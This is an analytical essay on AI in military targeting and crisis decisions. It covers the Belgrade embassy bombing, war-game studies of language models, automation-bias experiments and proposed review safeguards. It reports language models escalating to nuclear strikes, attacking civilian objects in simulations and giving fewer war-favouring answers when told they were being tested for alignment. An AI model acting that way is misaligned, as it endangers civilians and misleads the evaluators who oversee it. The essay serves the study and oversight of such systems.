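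One officer nearly stopped the strike. He learned of the proposal by chance and remembered information placing the directorate a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found evidence supporting his doubts, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was already on its way. The staff there later said they thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate directorate target.

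Around midnight an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 people.

The UN Security Council met within hours at China's request, opening at 3:43 a.m., according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest Over Attack* (1999). Crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated outside American missions and damaged some of them. On 10 May, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, China demanded a public apology, a full investigation with published results, and severe punishment for those responsible. It also suspended high-level military exchanges and its human-rights dialogue with the United States, and postponed arms control talks.

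President Clinton apologised several times, but China rejected the American explanation when Pickering delivered it in June. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that China initially considered an accident impossible because American weapons technology was too good. Such a belief can make a deliberate attack seem more likely than an accident. Suppose that, before the bombing, a Chinese official had put the chance of a deliberate American attack on the embassy at one in 1,000 and the chance of an accidental one at one in 100. After the bombing, an accident would be ten times as likely as a deliberate attack. If American technology seemed good enough to reduce the chance of an accident to one in 10,000, a deliberate attack would be ten times as likely as an accident.

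The official's reasoning is flawed because precise bombs can still be aimed at the wrong place. The Americans chose the wrong point, and the bombs hit it. An armed force that boasts about the accuracy of its targeting software may likewise find it harder to convince anyone that a strike was an accident.

China did not enter the war, and NATO's campaign ended in June, but the bombing damaged diplomacy. Pickering told his hosts that the United States had always expected to need China's support at the Security Council to settle the Kosovo crisis, and that the bombing had badly affected China's policy on the crisis. China could have vetoed the council's resolution on the settlement but abstained. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million for the casualties and $28 million for the building.

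In a report to Congress quoted in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000), Tenet called the bombing "a painful wake-up call" about keeping databases current. Almost 27 years after the bombing, another outdated entry apparently put the school at Minab on a strike list.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play governments to study how they handle crises. The early results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and had them choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, even when no country had attacked another, and they tended to build up their arms. Escalation often came suddenly. GPT-4 and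 Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks for about 7 per cent of its actions.

Elbaum and Panter repeated one of these scenarios with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Telling it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, but a test of one small model is weak support for that conclusion. It is better evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions.

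*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of language models and national-security experts in a crisis game. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams in separate runs. Midway through, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to use the AI weapon for automated targeting more often than the experts did, but all three models also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices.

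Whether the researchers described the weapon as highly accurate had no detectable effect on the experts' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that senior officials will automatically allow for a system's error rate.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

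GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it rarely went beyond nuclear posturing and lost every time. When the scenario had a final turn, it typically threatened all-out nuclear attack, and it won six of eight games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

The games also included accidents, in which the program sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one and only that leader knew. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. Two of the three all-out wars in the tournament began this way. This resembles the Belgrade problem, except that neither side could call the other to explain.

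Payne's games had winners and losers, and he assigned one side a risk-tolerant leader, which may have encouraged aggression. Models looked more restrained when asked to recommend a course of action to a named state. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

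The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the two states' real policies.

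Even the language of the question can change whether a model recommends a strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a crisis in which their side alone had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Tests may also make models look more cautious than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 21, but it fell to 7 when he added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. The added sentence also changed what most influenced the ratings, from the chance of success (for 17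 of the 20 models) to civilian deaths (for 12).

### Software that proposes targets has a narrower job

A model that plays a president in a war game can negotiate, threaten, wait or attack. Software that proposes targets is used after people have decided to attack, and it cannot propose a ceasefire. It can still contribute to escalation by omitting a political fact or speeding up the strikes, but these experiments did not test either. A model's readiness to threaten nuclear war in a game therefore reveals very little about an image-recognition program that finds launchers.

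The simulations are more relevant to language models that help with planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operations plans and test them in automated war games, starting with the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A staff officer who asks such a system how to deter an opponent asks much the same question the researchers did.

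Drinkall's own experiment comes closest to target selection. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 ran countries in 90 simulated crises and chose what to strike. All three attacked some civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per crisis and Gemini averaged 0.90. The models also chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value that Drinkall assigned to them rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were older general-purpose models working without a lawyer or a commander, so the figures don't show how often a current military system would make errors.

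### Real incidents

To blame an escalation on a recommendation, an investigator would have to show that the opponent reacted to that strike and that staff would not have ordered it without the software. Iran's reaction to the strike on the school in Minab is hard to separate from its reaction to the rest of the opening assault. In Gaza, political leaders wanted an intense campaign anyway, so staff might have ordered the same strikes without the software.

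The false, AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship came closer to causing escalation, because the US military began planning a response that could have meant a confrontation with China. But it was an intelligence report rather than a targeting recommendation, and no attack followed. None of these is a clear case of a recommendation causing escalation, though so little has been disclosed about Maven's use that one could exist without outsiders knowing.

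People can also cause a disaster by rejecting what a machine correctly reports. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, but it did not widen the war. Some historians think that Iran's leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to join Iraq's side, and that this helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire two weeks later.

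The Vincennes case supports the argument that better information can calm a crisis. So do the American satellite photographs of 1961, which showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, although many in Washington had feared it had a large lead. In Belgrade, software that checked each target's coordinates against current phone books and diplomatic lists might well have identified the embassy.

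But information that reassures one side can alarm the other. If software shows a commander that the enemy's launchers are still in their sheds, he has less reason to fear a sudden attack. He also knows where to bomb them, so the enemy may move or fire them first. Better information is more likely to calm a crisis when it corrects a false alarm than when it exposes forces the other side relies on for its survival.

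### Who should notice the danger?

An analyst can learn a lot about one building but usually can't judge how a foreign government will react to its destruction. The analyst may not be cleared to know some of the relevant facts, such as a bunker's role in nuclear command, which may be known only to a few specialists. Several strikes together may also escalate a war, even if each one seems unlikely to do so when reviewed separately.

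The analyst should still report who uses the building, which foreigners may be inside and how certain the identification is. The commander sees the whole campaign and can delay a strike, slow the pace or ask diplomats for advice. But only political leaders have the authority to decide whether to kill a head of state, endanger a third state's citizens or stop the bombing for talks.

Political leaders can't examine hundreds of targets a day, but they can decide in advance which kinds need their approval and set times when the commander must stop and ask whether to continue. Under American doctrine, politically risky strikes can already be referred to them, but someone lower in the chain of command has to recognise the risk.

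Nobody asked what China would think of the Belgrade strike, because the file described the target as a Yugoslav supply office. Pickering said that the file had mistakenly received no review outside the Defense Department after European Command submitted it. Diplomats who knew the Chinese embassy's address therefore never saw the proposal. One officer knew that the location was probably wrong, but he called working-level contacts, and the senior managers who might have stopped the strike never heard from him.

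Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers who model crises may need to look more closely at lower levels of command, because AI advice could affect decisions there. Superiors also have to pass information down, even if they only order their subordinates to spare a particular general, without mentioning the secret talks he is about to attend.

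## Why do operators accept recommendations without asking these questions?

The way armed forces organise the work probably explains more than automation bias, which is operators' tendency to trust the machine too much. The organisation of the work includes how many targets each person gets, how long they have, what evidence they can see, and what they assume a colleague has already checked. Automation bias is the usual explanation, but experiments with soldiers and cadets find less of it than many critics expect, and one finds the opposite.

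### Two ways to misjudge a machine

People with automation bias make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, they act on wrong advice. The analyst in the invented port town would make one by accepting the label "anti-ship missile storage" when the photographs show drainage pipes. In an error of omission, they fail to act because no alert came. The same analyst might not look for a clinic next door because the software usually marks clinics and this time marked nothing. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have made this error at Minab. Automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

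Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right, can also kill people. For example, an officer might order a strike on a building because he trusts his old map over software that correctly warns the building is now a school.

Someone who accepts 95 per cent of a system's recommendations is not necessarily biased, since the 5 per cent they reject may be exactly the wrong ones. To tell whether an operator has accepted a wrong recommendation or rejected a right one, researchers have to know which recommendations were right, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but often impossible in a war.

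### What 236 cadets did with wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a nine-country survey that two of the researchers had run in 2022.

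Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of each picture hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

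The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

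The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The last row comes from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Its higher figures are the relevant ones for an operator facing a wrong recommendation. The cadets followed about one in 12 wrong recommendations, and the public between one in five and one in six.

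The figures for correct advice are much weaker evidence of aversion than they seem, because they count everyone who kept their first answer, including people who were already right. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 trials, the cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, so most probably had nothing to correct. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, but this way of counting would produce that result even if nobody distrusted the AI. They acknowledge they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

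The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The public hardly reacted to either description.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it. During practice, the public scored only 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The groups also took the test three years apart, and chatbots became common in between.

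The design may also understate automation bias in real targeting. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator who opens Maven sees the yellow box first and has no earlier answer to defend. The test also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct their answers only after receiving advice.

### A little knowledge, and stated trust

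The full nine-country survey covered 9,000 adults, who did the same aircraft task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines how people's background in AI affects their use of its advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence.

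The study did not randomly assign knowledge of AI, so some other trait of the people who knew a little about it could explain why they relied on it too much. There is also little evidence about experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Still, the pattern is a reason for concern when an armed force adds users quickly. The number of Maven users doubled in nine months, so many of them probably had only a little experience with it.

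*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko asked them about AI for strategic decisions, varying the features of the systems he described. The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

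But he measured what officers said, not what they did with a recommendation. He had warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve the use of these technologies without trusting them. Officers who express healthy scepticism in a survey may therefore still approve recommendations without scrutiny.

### Experiments closer to a decision to strike

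Telling a friendly aircraft from an enemy one requires no judgement about civilian harm. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, studies a task closer to a legal decision. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system.

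*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

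The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It does not show that they examine either closely enough, since participants could trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many strikes recommended by each. Whether their extra caution toward software was a mistake depends on which source was more accurate.

This reluctance is hard to reconcile with the 20-second approvals that +972 Magazine's sources described, unless the officers in Gaza were following a policy. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. In either case, the commanders' rules were a large part of why officers accepted the recommendations.

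In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels on a screen affect a decision to shoot. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

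Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. The object in the stranger's hands mattered much more. With 81 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, and they had warned everyone that labels might be inaccurate. The trainees could also see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, whereas an analyst who receives a score based on two years of phone records has nothing so simple to look at.

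Civilians without that advantage did far worse in research at the Wharton business school, according to a student opinion article, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026). When an AI assistant was wrong, people followed it about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of following the wrong advice. Tripling the odds would, for example, raise a 50 per cent share to 75 per cent. The task was not military and Gupta's account is second-hand, but the finding is directly relevant to decisions made under deadlines.

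The gap between the cadets' 8 per cent and Wharton's three-quarters suggests that automation bias has no fixed rate. The rate depends on the task, the deadline and whether people can check the answer themselves. No published experiment appears to have tested an experienced targeting team over a long shift, with hundreds of recommendations and a superior waiting for the list. None of these researchers asked participants whether a correctly identified, lawful target was worth striking.

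### Too many targets, too little time

Even an unbiased operator can run out of time. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. Reviewing each one for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or roughly ten hours apiece for a team of 20. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or nearly four months of eight-hour days for the same team, without a day off. A commander who wants the whole list reviewed in a week therefore limits how thorough the checks can be.

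An accurate system can make careful checking feel pointless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes. An operator would work for about 33 hours to find one error, and the other 199 checks would only confirm the recommendation. Skipping checks would save the operator a lot of tedious work, but strangers would suffer the consequences of the missed error.

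Some checks also take a fixed amount of time. To learn when civilians come and go from a house, someone has to watch it until a pattern appears. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross make this point in Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, using the example of the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The head of Central Command later said his forces had not had time to establish such a pattern. Old video would not have helped much, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

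When software prepares a list in minutes, commanders could use the time saved to have staff watch each house for longer or to strike more targets. US forces did the latter on the first day of the war with Iran, and their leaders' public statements favour speed. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes Admiral Cooper, who led the campaign, as saying that AI tools help commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

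Operators also have a personal reason to hurry. A superior notices within the hour if an analyst delays a strike on a missile launcher, but if the analyst mistakenly approves a strike on a civilian's house, the error may take months to emerge, or the military may never accept that it happened, as with the van at Barisha. Staff can learn from this to approve strikes on time, even if no one orders them to skip checks.

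### The belief that someone has checked

The false report about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran shows how a machine's error can reach people who don't know a machine was involved. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo, including secret intercepts and public information. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons, and the analyst used AI again to write up the result.

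Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the write-up had the standard format of an official intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this a textbook case of automation bias, which may be true of the analyst. But the officers who prepared to board the ship could have made the same mistake even if they had distrusted AI completely, because they trusted a familiar kind of document, for which a trained person has normally weighed the sources.

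Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. An operator who sees a targeting score of 0.87 beside a warehouse cannot tell whether it rests on yesterday's photograph or a six-year-old database entry. Stewart and Hinds warn that if one program's output feeds another, a small early error can grow at each step and may be impossible to trace afterwards.

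A long chain of approvals can also reduce the total effort spent checking targets. Suppose an officer with sole responsibility for a target would spend 30 minutes on it. If five reviewers each spend only five minutes because they assume the other four are being careful, the target gets 25 minutes in all. Much of that time will probably go to rereading the same summary.

Dobos and colleagues describe a related mechanism called moral buffering, in which people feel less guilt about a decision when they can share the blame with a machine or with the superiors who authorised it. They did not test this mechanism, but it would help explain why someone with doubts might still approve a target, especially when they alone would have to defend a refusal.

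Officials caught the mistake about the ship, perhaps because boarding a Chinese vessel is rare and obviously dangerous enough to make someone look again. The 640th building on a list of 1,000 attracts much less attention, although the people inside are in more danger than the ship's crew was.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In two accidents with older air-defence systems, crews made opposite mistakes about their machines. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the published summary of the British inquiry.

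The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. According to the summary, the rules of engagement were also too weak to protect friendly aircraft, and Patriot crews trained to react quickly and engage early. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working.

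Patriot batteries also shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot, and tracked a second, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar. They appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two of their 11 kills were therefore friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure for the share of engagements that hit friendly forces. At that rate, a crew could not safely accept a classification without question.

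The crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission that their Army training had encouraged. An investigation found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", according to Wavell Room. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought the Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators too small a role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why it had never led to a robust fix, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

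In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes disregarded or misread correct data. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code, which had probably come from another aircraft on the ground.

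Kahn and colleagues count this as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. But the crew may never have realised that they were contradicting the system, which makes it a less clear example of algorithm aversion. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read the figures elsewhere and notice that they were rising. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, the crew had been expecting Iranian fighters, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide. Fogarty thought stress and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

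The two crews treated their machines differently, but both mistook a harmless aircraft for an attacker. Both expected an attack, had little time, and believed they might die if they waited. Fear and expectation may therefore explain more than a general attitude to computers. An operator who already thinks a neighbourhood is full of fighters may accept a recommendation because it fits that belief, and ignore the same system when it reports a family in the house.

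### Biased operators or bad procedures?

Wolf observes that legal debate about checking AI recommendations has concentrated on operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases. This focus can give the impression that better operators would solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues accept that standard procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, they attribute the excess trust to a decision higher up rather than to the operator's automation bias.

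Asking whether a more sceptical operator would have stopped the strike helps tell the explanations apart. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If operators follow wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, they will approve about four of the 50. At Wharton's rate, they will approve about 38. But if the evidence of each error is in a file that operators have no time to open, even sceptics will approve almost all 50, unless they refuse whole batches.

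The bias explanation fits Minab only in part. Some staff may have trusted Maven too much, but the commanders who approved targets despite the alerts about old records overrode a machine's correct warning.

Organisations also shape attitudes that look personal. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and that military leaders set norms that influence whether subordinates adopt it. Sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. That could reflect their age, but it could equally reflect their rank, because junior analysts have less freedom to miss a deadline.

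Individual judgement still matters, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed in September 1983. An early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov could not inspect the software, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, a factor the software did not take into account. He refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Petrov later said that nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on.

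Petrov's job required him to judge whether an attack was real. Most people who review targeting recommendations have no comparable duty to judge whether a strike makes political sense. As Shereshevsky points out, the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons. But an operator whose instructions mention only identity and legality has no obvious reason to reject a target that passes both tests, even when the strike would wreck a negotiation.

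## Which safeguards make people ask these questions, and do they work?

The best-supported safeguards show a reviewer new evidence or give the reviewer enough time to examine it. No published study appears to have tested any of them in a working targeting cell, so the case for them comes from laboratory experiments, commanders' opinions and estimates of staff hours. Most help people ask what a target is and whether they may lawfully attack it, but very few make anyone ask whether the strike would serve the aim of the war.

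### Training

Training is meant for operators who never ask how the software might be wrong. The US military had begun to offer similar training before the war with Iran. A May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), describes a reopened Army school for red teams, which challenge plans, and a course on cognitive bias that Joint Special Operations Command built into its mission rehearsals. The Army has since stopped paying for the red-team instructors. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence gave basic training in reducing civilian harm to 212 people before it lost most of its staff. By comparison, Maven has more than 100,000 users, though presumably only a minority of them choose targets.

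Training seems to help people reject a computer's wrong instructions more than it helps them notice problems the computer fails to report. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues warned some participants in a simulated flight task about automation bias. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions, but they still missed problems that the computer had not reported. Staff who expect Maven to flag stale intelligence may likewise miss it when Maven doesn't. A short course could even increase overreliance, since people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much in the nine-country aircraft survey.

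Practice with planted errors may work better than a lecture. Airport security staff see fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens, which keeps them alert and shows how many they miss. A targeting cell could do the same in rehearsals. If one recommendation in 20 is planted, checking them takes 5 per cent of the reviewers' time, and the commander learns how often the cell approves a planted error, such as a school. The method needs strict separation from live operations so that a fake target never reaches an aircraft.

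### What the screen shows

An operator can hardly ask how old the evidence is if the screen shows only a label and a score. A better screen would show each fact's date and source, and put the contrary evidence beside the label. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned and commented on, describes how complex systems merge several analyses into one output. People used to be involved in each analysis, but the operator may now have only the final result to approve or reject.

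Reading a date takes seconds, but someone must first do the harder work of recording the dates and connecting the databases. At Minab, no screen could have shown the analyst's 2019 note while it was stored in a system that did not send data to the main one.

Warnings also fail if people can dismiss them. Senior commanders reportedly approved targets for the first day of the war despite alerts about old records. A stronger design would keep a flagged target off the list until someone had checked it. But if 300 of 1,000 records are old, holding them all will tempt the commander to switch the function off. Holding only the old records of buildings in towns would be easier to justify.

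Words for confidence need the same care as numbers, because if intelligence and operations staff use "probable" differently, a planner may read an analyst's doubt as near certainty. In a 2022 plan, the Pentagon told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms both groups use for levels of certainty. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the resulting work fell short of the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed that conclusion.

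The order of information could matter too. The West Point cadets, who rarely followed wrong advice, had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Software could hide its label until the analyst has written down what the image shows. This would take perhaps a minute per target, and nobody seems to have tried it with real targeting staff.

### A written reason for approval

A form can make officers consider questions that the software leaves out. Before approving a strike on the warehouse in the invented port town, the officer might have to write down the evidence that it holds missiles this week, who else the strike could hurt, and how destroying it would help reopen the shipping lane. At three minutes each, 1,000 such entries would take 50 staff hours.

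Skitka and her colleagues also found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports requiring written reasons only if somebody later reads them. Otherwise staff will paste in the same sentence each time or let a language model write it. A commander could pick 20 entries a day and ask the staff who wrote them to explain them.

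In a hurried targeting cell, an analyst who delays a strike must explain the delay. Requiring a written reason only for approvals reverses this, making it easier to reject a target. That protects civilians, but a tired analyst could also let a missile launcher escape to avoid filling in a form. For fleeting targets, a recorded spoken reason might be enough.

### A check from another source

A second reviewer helps mainly when they have different evidence. In another experiment by Skitka's group, two-person crews, whose members both watched the same system, were as likely as people working alone to follow a computer's wrong instructions or to miss what it had failed to report.

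The ICRC wants users to be able to compare an output with another source, and thinks an attacker who relies on one output alone is unlikely to have met the legal duty to assess the available information. A building could be checked against a recent photograph or a local business directory, but checking a man with a high score may take days of surveillance, so this safeguard is much harder to apply to a list of thousands of people.

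Red teams can check more than the target's identity. Under American doctrine, they are meant to explore alternatives from the perspective of "adversaries and others". Of the safeguards here, this one is best suited to the danger of escalation, because a red team could ask how China would interpret a strike near its embassy, but only if it sees the target and has access to people who know about China. A red team of junior officers from the same cell would probably raise fewer objections about escalation.

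### Limits on targets per reviewer

No form or screen helps a reviewer who has 20 seconds. Lyngaas reports that General Erik Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. If each target needs 20 minutes of review, 1,000 targets need about 333 staff hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. The table adds more realistic conditions one after another.

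| Condition added | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| Eight full hours of review per shift | 42 |
| Only six hours of review per shift, to allow for breaks and handovers | 56 |
| Two people review each target separately | 112 |
| The cell works seven days a week and each person works five | 156 |

At the early pace against Iran, about 340 targets a day, the last figure falls to 53 people. They would need to be skilled and have security clearances, and an armed force cannot hire such people in the week before a war. But 20 people, each reviewing for six hours a day, could review 1,000 fixed sites in under three days, so starting early removes much of the burden.

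Approvals can be limited to the number of targets that reviewers have time to check. At 20 minutes per target, a reviewer can handle 18 in six hours, so a cell with ten reviewers could approve at most 180 per shift with one review each. Any more would have to wait unless a senior officer signed an exception. The limit gives the commander a reason to ask which targets matter most, a question everyone can avoid when approvals are unlimited.

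Equal time for every target is also wasteful. Spending five minutes on each of 800 isolated military sites and an hour on each of 200 doubtful ones takes 267 hours, a fifth less than spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,000. The sorting has to use facts such as the age of the record and the number of homes nearby. If it relies on the target's label, a school listed as a naval base may get the five-minute review.

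The evidence for slowing down is indirect but fairly good. In the Wharton research, a 30-second limit made people far more likely to follow wrong AI advice, and the ICRC cites a US Army handbook for the view that "tactical patience" can reduce civilian casualties. But a launcher may fire and kill people during the review, so an exception for urgent threats makes sense, provided staff count how often they use it.

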